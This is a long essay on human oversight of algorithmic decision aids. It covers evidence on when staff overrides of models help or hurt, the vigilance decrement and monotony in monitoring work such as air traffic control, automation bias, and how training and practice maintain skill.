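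The evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that staff should adjust a model's inputs and leave its output alone. This fits Dawes's advice that people supply the facts and a formula combine them. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* also reports that forecasts were more accurate when an algorithm learned how much weight to give human judgement than when people adjusted the algorithm's forecasts. But the two retail experiments involved different software and decisions, so other things could explain why one lost money and the other made it. A chain could test the idea by randomly assigning similar products to three groups, in which merchants change the forecast, change the final stock or change nothing.

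### Whose wishes the managers followed

Another study of car parts shows that the same staff can overrule a model both well and badly. *Human in the Loop*, a working paper by Choi, Forker and colleagues (2022), examines a retailer that supplies almost half a million parts. An average shop has room for about 25,000, and managers could override a model that predicted which parts would sell in which shops. The researchers described the results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*.

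Managers overrode the model in 48% of decisions. They were probably wrong to do so in 38% of all decisions and right in only about 10%, so by this count roughly one override in five was good. If a good override gained as much as a bad one lost, half would have to be good to break even. In a further 10% of decisions, managers left the model alone when they could have improved on it.

*AI or human decisions* (2024), published by AICPA & CIMA, the accounting body that paid for the research, describes a good override as one that anticipated a change in the model's own estimate of whether a part would sell. This measure probably understates how often managers were right, because a manager who knew something that never affected the model's estimate would have been counted as wrong. Football analysts have the same problem when they use a model to judge coaches who disagree with it. Actual sales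 would be a better test, but they can't show whether a part that wasn't on the shelf would have sold.

The managers did better than the model when there was little data, as with new products, and when demand was volatile. They did worse when they gave in to shop owners. The retailer owns some of its shops, and others belong to independent owners, who tend to be careful with cash and suspect the model is a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they chose to stock less than it recommended 7% of the time for company-owned shops and 37% of the time for independent ones. Many of the parts they left out of the independent shops would probably have sold.

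An early abstract, *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, attributes this to accountability, because analysts tend to adopt the views of the people who evaluate them. Owners may still be useful to talk to. AICPA & CIMA also reports that managers with broad jobs, such as sales managers, made better overrides than stock planning specialists, partly because they had access to owners' local knowledge. An owner may know that a local garage is about to close, but may also want to keep cash in the bank. A manager has to use that knowledge without simply adopting the owner's preference. Because the owner's money is at stake, the owner may also disagree with the retailer about which parts were worth stocking.

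### Knowing something isn't enough

People are poor at judging how much their private information is worth, so having some is not always a good reason to overrule a model. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, describes a study in which Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand with an algorithm's help. Many settled on a fixed compromise between their own figure and the algorithm's. As a result, they relied on the algorithm too much when they knew something important and too little when they didn't. Telling them which facts the algorithm already used reduced the problem, because they could see whether their own information was new. This is easy to copy. For example, a controller who knows that a model has no wind reports from pilots can judge when such a report is a reason to overrule it.

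Wang and colleagues, in the same issue, ran a field experiment with loan evaluators. The evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four versions of the job. The evaluators added most when they used contradictions in the algorithm's assessment to decide when to overrule it. So staff can improve on a model by overruling it in real work, as the results for the better judges also suggest, but this depends on their having a usable sign that the model is wrong.

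### Aversion, appreciation and blame

Staff also override or comply for reasons that have little to do with whether the model is right. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on a model after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people who had watched a model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Repeated work could make this worse, because someone who handles 20 cases a day with a model that is right 85% of the time will see about three errors daily.

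Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. People in their experiments gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues mostly compared sources of advice that people had not yet seen fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's errors. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between it and their own estimate, and experienced forecasters gave its advice less weight than beginners did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Trained staff who see a model's results every day look more like the people who turned away from the algorithm after seeing its errors.

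Staff may also follow a model to protect themselves. Kentucky judges had been receiving a risk level for each defendant for years when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. According to the Minneapolis Fed, a score of 13 was moderate and 14 was high, so judges could get different advice about two nearly identical defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared decisions before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, whose cases came with no new advice, as a control.

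Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for people at low and moderate risk. Some of the increase came from judges who had ignored the risk level before and now had to consider it. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. The recommendation even affected decisions about people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without a score.

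Albright's explanation is that when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, a recommendation shifts some of the blame to whoever designed it. The study doesn't show why judges acted as they did, though, and they might simply have read the policy as an instruction. Fear of blame also can't always decide the outcome, since the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied released more than half of the people the algorithm recommended detaining.

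McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how such fear affects decisions. Suppose that detaining someone harmless does 1 unit of harm to society and releasing someone who offends does 4. A judge should then release anyone whose risk is below 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. But if the algorithm recommends detention and the judge expects to suffer 5 more units of harm personally for releasing someone who offends, the threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. The judge will then jail defendants with a risk between 10% and 20% despite thinking they should be released, so whatever the judge learned about them is wasted.

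Sometimes staff accept a model's recommendation only because overriding it takes effort, or do nothing because that is easier than accepting or overriding. In the *Management Science* issue, Garcia and colleagues studied hotel managers who received price recommendations and could leave the price as it was. The managers had useful private information, but they changed prices too seldom, and the hotels would have earned more by letting the algorithm set prices.

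An organisation that counts only how often staff accept a model's advice can't tell these motives apart, because staff may reject advice out of aversion or real knowledge, and may accept it because it is good or out of fear. The organisation also has to count how often the overrides were right.

### Fewer overrides

The simplest remedy is to allow fewer adjustments. *Against Your Better Judgment*, a study of company forecasting, surveyed 149 forecasters and looked closely at four organisations. It advises firms to limit adjustments, make managers justify them in writing and check the results. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023), in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, found that adjustments improved only about half of the forecasts they were applied to in six sets of company data.

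A limit on overrides helps only if staff give up their worst overrides and keep their best. If they drop them at random, halving the number halves both the harm weak staff do and the good strong staff do. In the bail study, judges who overrode more often were no worse than the rest, so the number of overrides was a poor guide to their quality. Staff might also resent a strict limit and stop using the model altogether. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that allowing only slight adjustments worked almost as well as allowing large ones. Staff can slightly adjust a sales forecast, but not a choice between a turn and a climb.

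An employer could test a limit on overrides by capping the weekly number for some teams but not others, then comparing the share of overrides that were right in each group. If the share is higher under the limit, staff can tell their good overrides from their bad ones.

### A reason for each override

The evidence for asking staff to give reasons when they overrule a model is mostly the opinion of forecasting experts, though the argument for it is sensible. Someone with a specific reason, such as a pilot's report of smoke, can write it down quickly, while someone with only a vague feeling may reconsider. The reasons also build up a record that the employer can learn from. If staff cite a closed road in 50 overrides and are right in 45, the employer can add closed roads to the model. If they cite "experience" in 200 overrides and are right in 70, the employer learns that overrides made for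 that reason are usually wrong.

But staff can be right without being able to explain why. The nurses in the newborn unit could not at first say how they recognised an infection, and a rule that demanded a reason might have kept them quiet. The effort of writing down reasons could also discourage good overrides, as the effort of changing prices did in hotels. A fair experiment would require reasons in a random selection of cases and count both the good and the bad overrides that the requirement prevented. A short list of reasons that includes "something looks wrong" might preserve most of the good overrides, and staff could fill it in afterwards when the work is urgent.

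### Sending staff the uncertain cases

A model can often estimate how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and that it is confident in 700 of them and right in 665 of those, or 95%. It is then right in 185 of the other 300, or 62%. Staff who decided only those 300 cases would improve on the model if they were right in more than 185. That standard is much lower than the 85% they would have to beat if they decided every case. They would also have fewer than a third as many cases to look at, which may help them stay alert.

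The retail studies offer some support, because merchants and managers did best with new products and when demand was uncertain. McLaughlin and Spiess add that a model should sometimes give no recommendation when it is unsure, since staff can then use what they know without worrying about contradicting it.

But cases that are hard for a model may be hard for everyone. To do better, staff need relevant information that the model lacks, and in the thousand cases they would have to be right on more than 62% of the hardest ones. A model can also be wrong with high confidence because it lacks a decisive fact, as with Meehl's broken leg, and staff would not see those errors if they were shown only the uncertain cases. They should therefore still be able to step in on other cases when they learn of something unusual. To test this arrangement, an employer could randomly assign some uncertain cases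 to staff and leave others to the model. Staff should also receive a small random sample of confident cases, to measure the model's errors on them.

### More freedom for people with a good record

Since a few judges beat the algorithm and most didn't, a court would do best to let those few override it freely and hold the others closer to its advice, provided the difference between them lasts. Angelova and colleagues tested this by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose early record predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's had a rate 0.69 points above it in the later half, on average. The difference therefore persisted, but the uncertainty was large, and only 54 judges had enough cases for the test.

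Judging how well one person overrules a model takes many overrides with known results. If someone is right in 60% of overrides, an employer needs about 200 of them to have an 80% chance of telling that person from someone who is right half the time. If the person is right in 75%, about 30 are enough. The judges in the bail study made about 110 overrides each on average, which helps explain why the researchers could not identify the best ones. A merchant could make 200 overrides within weeks. A military planner may never make that many in real operations, but could build up a record in exercises.

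The employer also needs to know what would have happened under the rejected recommendation. Shops can find out by ignoring a small random share of overrides, and controllers' overrides can be tested in a simulator, where nobody is at risk. Without such a comparison, staff may never learn whether they or the model are better, as de Véricourt and Gurkan argue in the *Management Science* issue. For example, a doctor who always operates when the model says to wait will never see whether those patients would have recovered without the operation.

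Showing people their own record may change their behaviour even if their freedom to overrule the model stays the same. In an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, the share of managers willing to leave hiring to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they learned how well they had picked workers. Overconfidence had made them less willing. An employer could first give each person a regular count of their good and bad overrides, then test whether giving more freedom to those with the best records improves results in the following months. Some of the top scorers will have been lucky, so their later overrides should decide whether they keep that freedom.

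## What monotony does to the people in the loop

Someone who correctly overrules a model in a short test may still miss its errors at the end of a quiet shift. Checking recommendations is repetitive, and it gets duller as the model improves because there is less to correct. Psychologists have studied monotonous monitoring jobs since the 1940s, and their results bear on how much employers can expect from people who approve a model's choices.

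People use the word "monotony" for several problems that need different solutions. In *Monotony in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Straussberger (2006) distinguishes the nature of the work from the state of the worker. Work can be repetitive, as on a busy morning when every aircraft follows the same few routes, or uneventful, as on a night shift with hardly any flights. Either can lead to what Straussberger calls a state of monotony, in which people's bodies slow down, they feel sleepy and bored, and their performance goes up and down. Fatigue feels similar but builds up with time spent working, even when the work is interesting. A tired controller needs rest, but a bored one may recover as soon as the work changes.

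### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. The observers were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a radar operator's shift.

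Mackworth built a clock with a 6-inch pointer that moved in equal steps. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, the pointer jumped two steps at once about 12 times in each half-hour, and the watcher had to press a button when it did. A session usually lasted two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. In later studies, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

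An experiment for the FAA found something similar on a simulated radar screen. Fifty-two people each watched 16 targets for two hours, and ten times in each half-hour the letters or numbers beside a target changed. People took longer to notice the changes as the session went on, and men and women slowed down about equally.

Detection depends on more than the length of the watch. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people could spot the signal before the watch began. An employer might therefore gain more by making a model's errors easier to see than by shortening shifts. The National Academies chapter reports that people detect signals better when they last longer, up to about four seconds, and when they come at regular times or in expected places. People miss more signals when the ordinary items between them come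 quickly, even if the share of signals stays the same. A reviewer with 30 recommendations a minute would probably catch a smaller share of the errors than one with five.

### Lost attention or a stricter standard

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals as time passes. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from noise, or they may want more evidence before they report one. They may also have lapses of a few seconds when they stop looking.

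Signal detection theory separates the first two explanations. It assumes that each item gives the watcher some evidence that something is wrong, and that faulty items usually give more than sound ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence from faulty items and from sound ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting a fault.

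Suppose an inspector starts with a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the two averages. The table shows three hypothetical ways the inspector's detection rate could fall from 84% to 69%.

| What the inspector is doing | Faults caught | Sound items wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the watch | 84% | 16% |
| Seeing only half the difference (d′ = 1) | 69% | 31% |
| Wanting more evidence | 69% | 7% |
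| Not looking for 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

Anyone who counted only the faults caught would see the same decline in all three cases. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticize much of the research for doing this. The distinction matters because each case needs a different remedy. Clearer displays help someone who can't tell good items from bad. Someone who has become too reluctant to report faults may need reminding of the consequences of missing one, and someone who has stopped looking needs a break.

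Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review about 75 years of dispute over whether people on a long watch become less sensitive to signals or only stricter about reporting them. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became stricter but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 1979, Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them.

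Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses were produced by the way sensitivity was measured. Watchers in dull tasks hardly ever report a fault that isn't there, so their false alarms can't fall much further when they become stricter about what they report. The formula then shows a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for one group they added creatures without four legs, which were easy to report by mistake. Using only the real targets and these lures, they found that the watchers had become stricter but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues replied that Thomson's team had passed over a great deal of earlier evidence.

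Klein and Feltmate think that sensitivity does sometimes fall, but that a false-alarm rate near zero and lapses in looking can both look like a fall in sensitivity. A reanalysis of one large study found evidence of lapses where the study had seemed to show lost sensitivity. No single explanation is likely to cover every job, and a count of missed errors alone won't show which remedy to try, so an employer should record false alarms too.

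### Controllers with repetitive traffic

Watching a clock or flashing lights is much simpler than controlling a sector full of aircraft. Straussberger tested monotony on eight operational experts in a simulator, then on 24 controllers in a simulator and ten at a European control centre.

In the main simulation, each controller worked two 45-minute traffic scenarios. Some controllers had repetitive traffic and others had varied traffic. Straussberger measured their heart rate, skin conductance, blinking and brain activity, and asked how they felt. Controllers with repetitive traffic scored higher on a combined measure of heart rate, sleepiness and felt monotony, especially if traffic was light during the first scenario. By the second scenario, controllers were also fatigued, which was hard to separate from monotony.

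The effect on safety was less certain. Straussberger, Kallus and Schaefer (2005), in *Discussing Monotony in ATC*, report that controllers took longer to resolve conflicts when traffic was repetitive. They were also slower when something unexpected happened, though Straussberger describes this only as a tendency. Slower responses are a concern when a controller may have 104 seconds to act, but they aren't the same as missed conflicts.

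At the control centre, Straussberger compared more repetitive and less repetitive 90-minute periods of real work, identified by supervisors and from traffic records. Controllers reported more boredom and less motivation, attention and concentration when the traffic was repetitive. But their physiological measurements showed no overall difference, possibly because they kept themselves active, which they could do more freely at work than in an experiment. With only ten controllers, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

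Controllers said that repetitive traffic was less work. An employer who tested a new tool only by asking staff about their workload would count a result like this as a success and miss the fall in concentration. The same could happen with a tool that recommends tactics, because approving a good recommendation is easier than thinking of one.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explains why a better machine can leave people with a harder job. Designers automate a process because they think a machine will do it better than people, then ask people to check that the machine is doing it properly. Mackworth's results suggest that people start to miss rare faults after about half an hour of watching for them. People also lose practice at the work itself, yet must take over when the machine fails, often when the situation is most difficult.

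Another of Bainbridge's ironies is that if a computer chooses well because it uses more facts and works faster than a person, the person can't work through the same facts in time to check its choice. The person can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. A battle manager with three minutes to look at 300 generated solutions, as the DASH-2 numbers implied, is in this position, and so is a traffic manager who sees a route but not the forecast behind it.

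Reliable machines also make people look less often, which psychologists call complacency. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers were also supposed to catch any engine faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines did much better.

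Complacency comes from having too much else to do, unlike the vigilance decrement, which usually appears when people have little to do. It is partly sensible to look away from a machine that is nearly always right, because the time is better spent elsewhere. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They concluded the same about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Training and instructions didn't prevent that bias. So an employer can't assume that other work will keep reviewers alert, because it may stop them from checking at all.

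Rare errors are hard to catch, even for someone who is rested and looking for them. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, a little like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people mostly became more reluctant to report them and lost little of their ability to see them.

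### A model that is wrong 20 times in 1,000

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two tactics, and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the 980 good ones, which are respectable rates for a dull job. The reviewer corrects 10 errors but introduces about 20, so the number of correct choices falls from 980 to about 970.

The reviewer's skill isn't the problem. If the same person reviewed a model that was wrong 150 times in 1,000, the same rates would repair 75 errors and spoil 17 good recommendations, a gain of 58. A reviewer improves the total if

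h × e > f × (1 − e)

where h is the share of errors caught, f is the share of good recommendations wrongly rejected, and e is the model's error rate. With h at 50% and f at 2%, the reviewer helps as long as the model is wrong more than about 3.8% of the time. An employer who upgrades the model and keeps the same review may cross that line without noticing.

The reviewer could do better by rejecting fewer recommendations. In signal detection terms, this reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is about 2.05. If all mistakes are equally serious, the best criterion for rejecting a recommendation at that sensitivity is so strict that the reviewer would catch only about four of the 20 errors and spoil about two good recommendations, a net gain of two in a thousand. Some of what looks like failing vigilance may therefore be a sensible response to how rare the errors are.

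Stakes matter here as they do for overrides. The reviewer who repairs 10 and spoils 20 does more good than harm if a missed error is more than twice as harmful as a needless rejection. That is usually true in air traffic control, and a reviewer who became stricter through boredom would do real damage.

An employer can also send each rejected recommendation to a colleague who hasn't been staring at the same stream of recommendations. Suppose the colleague is right nine times in ten and reviews about 30 rejections per thousand cases. They would confirm nine of the 10 rejections that caught real errors and wrongly uphold about two of the others. The number of correct decisions would rise to about 987 per thousand. The 30 extra reviews are little work in tax inspection but may take too long for a controller with a conflict under way.

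### Following people for longer

A short experiment can't show most of the effects of monotony. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and a volunteer gets 28 recommendations, there is a 57% chance that the volunteer never sees an error. Researchers usually avoid this problem by making errors more common, but that also makes them easier to catch.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that compared people's decisions with and without an algorithm's help. The median number of decisions per person was 28. Only 51 of the trials (18.6%) measured whether the effect changed as people used the algorithm more, or lingered after they lost it. About three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. An AI tool did the searching and screening,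 and a researcher corrected what it extracted from the papers it kept, so the review may have missed some trials, though it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall picture.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring four effects. The invented figures below show how the effects fit together, using the shares of controllers' decisions that are right on one day.

| Controllers' experience of the model | Decisions right |
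|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Have it today for the first time | 86% |
| Have had it for months and have it today | 83% |
| Had it for months but not today | 77% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 6 points. The habituation effect is the change from long use, here a loss of 3 points. Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 3 points for staff who always have the model over staff who never do. The skilling effect compares staff who have just lost the model with staff who never had it. Here it is a loss of 3 points, which would be a sign of skill fade.

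A trial that measured only the global effect would find a small benefit, but it wouldn't show that the benefit used to be twice as large or that something about long use is reducing it. Even the four effects don't show why this happens. Staff may have started accepting all the advice, or bad advice may have annoyed them so much that they ignore all of it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out.

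They propose a "stepped double wedge" to measure all four. The organisers randomly assign some staff to have the model throughout and some never to have it. The rest either start or stop using it, on different dates. After the first of these dates, the trial always includes people in each row of the table.

A simpler design tosses a coin for each case to decide whether the person sees the model's recommendation. It is cheap, but it can misestimate the model's benefit because the same person's assisted and unassisted cases affect one another. Suppose that long use makes people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with a model that is right 85% of the time, whether or not it is right in a given case. Their accuracy gains 8.5 points from the cases where the model is right and loses 1.5 from those where it is wrong, for a net gain of 7 points. In a trial that shows the recommendation in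 only half the cases, the habit grows half as strong, so the trial understates the benefit by 3.5 points. If the model's mistakes gradually lead people to ignore it, the trial overstates the benefit.

In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, with the habit in this example, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than the coin-toss design only when there were more than about 830 decision-makers. The median trial in their collection had 89. Staff who work together also talk to each other, so a fair trial might have to assign whole control centres or warehouses to the groups. A large employer already planning to introduce a model in stages could do this at little extra cost by choosing the order of the sites at random and recording decisions at the sites that are still waiting.

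### What repetition does for people

Defenders of repetitive work can argue that it supplies the practice Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition needs. Practice can also protect against the vigilance decrement. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic. Their performance then held steady through the session, declining only on tasks that still needed deliberate effort.

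Real jobs may also hold people's attention better than a laboratory clock. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched complex displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal, so complexity doesn't reliably prevent this.

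Repetition may also teach people how to use a model. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), volunteers judged ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect plenty of evidence and use the aid often. Once they were free to choose, they did both less than before, but still performed better than in trials without the aid. They kept some of the good habit, though the experiment covers only a short period.

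What people learn depends on whether they can see which choice caused a result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people playing a naval game. Once a minute, each player divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI adviser for each. The score came at the end of the game, up to seven minutes later, and depended on the whole sequence of choices. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and so changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. Planners who use several tools and wait months for a result would face the same difficulty.

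Reviewing gives people less of this useful practice than choosing does. A controller who picks a tactic has to think about the aircraft first, and soon sees whether the tactic worked. A reviewer can approve a good recommendation without thinking about it and still see a good result. Repetition can therefore make staff better at a job but worse at checking a model that does the job for them.

### Remedies that people have tested

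Mackworth found that telling people to pay closer attention made no difference. A half-hour break, or even an interruption by telephone, reduced or removed the decline in performance, and so did telling people how they were doing. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Inspectors and tax officials can easily be given short breaks, but a controller can't leave a sector unattended. Someone has to take over, and the handover carries its own risks.

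In Straussberger's simulation, controllers who exercised during their break felt less monotony afterwards. The benefit was no greater after repetitive traffic than after other traffic, so exercise may simply wake people up. Monotony also eased when traffic grew busier from the first scenario to the second, and Straussberger suggests using forecasts to give controllers positions where traffic is about to pick up. Evidence from the control centre was mixed. Controllers who noticed such a change were more motivated but also scored higher on the combined monotony measure.

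Rotating people between tasks is the usual remedy for boredom, and Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino measured its effects in a 2012 study of a Japanese bank. They used two and a half years of records from staff who processed home loan applications in many small steps. People worked faster within a single day if they kept to the same step, but over a longer period those who had done a variety of steps were faster. An employer could therefore keep someone on one task for the day and change it between days. But the study measured speed, so it doesn't show that rotation would help a reviewer notice a model's errors. Someone watching for rare faults may need a change within the hour, much sooner than a loan clerk would.

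Airports test screeners with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, then immediately tells the screener that the image was a test. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback, and shows the airport what share of targets they catch. According to the National Academies chapter, people who start out with frequent signals go on detecting more of them even after the signals become rare, so the feedback may have lasting value.

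An employer could do the same with a model's recommendations. Adding 30 deliberate errors to the 1,000 cases would raise the error rate from 2% to about 5%. It would also measure the reviewer's catch rate to within about 18 percentage points either way, and more precisely after a few months. The planted errors must resemble the model's real ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted tactic is carried out. That is simple for a tax audit list, but planting errors in live air traffic control would be far too dangerous.

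If planted cases work by making people readier to report a problem, they will also lead people to reject more good recommendations. Suppose they move the reviewer in the example from rejecting 2% of good recommendations to rejecting 5%. With the same sensitivity, the reviewer would catch about 13 of the real errors instead of 10, but reject about 49 good recommendations instead of 20. That is about nine extra needless rejections for each extra error caught. This is worthwhile at an airport, where a needless rejection means opening a bag, but not in a warehouse where all mistakes do about the same harm.

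Automated systems can also return some of the work to people. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had an automatic system return engine monitoring to volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of the session. After the system resumed monitoring, the volunteers caught more of the faults it missed. Air traffic researchers have taken up the general idea, and SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Concept Description*, from the European research project MINIMA, describes concepts for guiding controllers' vigilance and attention.

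Handing work back can cause more errors than it prevents if the model is much better than the staff. Suppose staff who are right 80% of the time take every tenth case from a model that is right 98% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, they would make about 18 more mistakes than the model, nearly as many as the 20 errors the reviewer was there to catch. An employer can reduce these extra mistakes by handing back only the kinds of case that staff handle as well as the model does. Staff can also make their own choice before seeing the model's, with a colleague settling any disagreement. They would then have to think about each of those cases, and would find out straight away when their choice differed from the model's.

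## What training adds, and how the skill is kept

Handing cases back to staff helps only if they still know how to handle them. Staff can practise the job itself, learn when to trust a particular model, or learn tactics from a model that they would not have found alone. Any of these might improve decisions, but if a model takes over the work, staff lose the practice that made them good at it.

### Practice and years of service

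Years in a job don't guarantee the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought skill depends on. In 2005, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 comparisons of doctors with more and fewer years in practice. In 32 of them, the longer-serving doctors did worse on every measure, such as medical knowledge and use of recommended treatments. They did better on every measure in only one. This may be partly because older doctors trained under older guidelines, but their years of work had evidently not brought them up to date.

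Recent practice may matter more than total experience. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. How much a pilot had flown recently predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

Training should cover decision-making as well as handling. Parakh and Feigh cite European helicopter safety data in which most fatal crashes were attributed to errors in decision-making rather than in perception or execution.

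People learn to recognise what kind of case they have by practising on varied cases. A trainee who resolves ten catch-up conflicts in a row learns to use speed control, but never has to identify a conflict as a catch-up. In 2003, Hatala, Brooks and Norman taught beginners to read heart traces, with some practising one diagnosis at a time and others practising a mixture. On new traces, those who practised a mixture got nearly half right, and the others got 30%.

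A simulator lets an instructor choose the mix of situations and explain each mistake immediately. In 2011, Cook and colleagues pooled 609 studies of simulation training for health workers. Compared with no training, simulation improved skills in a test by about 1.1 standard deviations, so the average trained person did better than about 86% of untrained people. The effect on patients was about 0.5 standard deviations, so the average result with trained staff was better than about 69% of results with untrained staff. Far fewer studies measured effects on patients. Most of the comparisons were with no training, so they don't show that simulators work better than other ways of teaching.

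The benefit of training also shrinks with each added hour. In 1973, Povenmire and Roscoe gave groups of student pilots 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer. The students then needed about 45, 40, 39 and 38 hours in the air to pass their flight test. The first three hours on the ground saved about five in the air, and the last four saved less than one.

Practice can't make every job learnable. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald calculated in 2014 that time spent on deliberate practice accounted for 24% of the differences in performance between people in the most predictable activities and 4% in the least predictable. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need a regular environment to develop skill. The figure for the professions was under 1%, though few studies covered them and hours of practice are hard to measure there.

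### Learning when to believe a model

Someone can be good at a job and still misjudge a model's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. They limited the public group to people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

Each person decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds per round. They answered, then usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing,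 and chose at random whether the advice was right.

The table covers the five easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, and only the advice labelled as AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (automation bias) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
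| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the best measure of automation bias because it leaves out the rounds where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and opinions about AI. By this estimate, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice.

The aversion figures are harder to interpret. The table counts 516 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the 524 or so that the design would have given 236 cadets, so the 44.4% probably includes many rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer. If so, similar figures for the two groups don't show that they distrusted good advice equally. Rejecting good advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account,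 the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

The cadets also considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Giving more weight to well-tested models is a good habit with real ones, but it couldn't help in the experiment because the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other.

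We can't tell from the experiment what training changed, because nobody assigned cadets to different courses. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but they also differed from the public in other ways. They were already better at the task, getting 77% right during practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets took the survey in 2025, and the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Within each group, people who knew more about AI were no better at resisting bad advice, which is a reason to doubt that lessons about AI made the difference.

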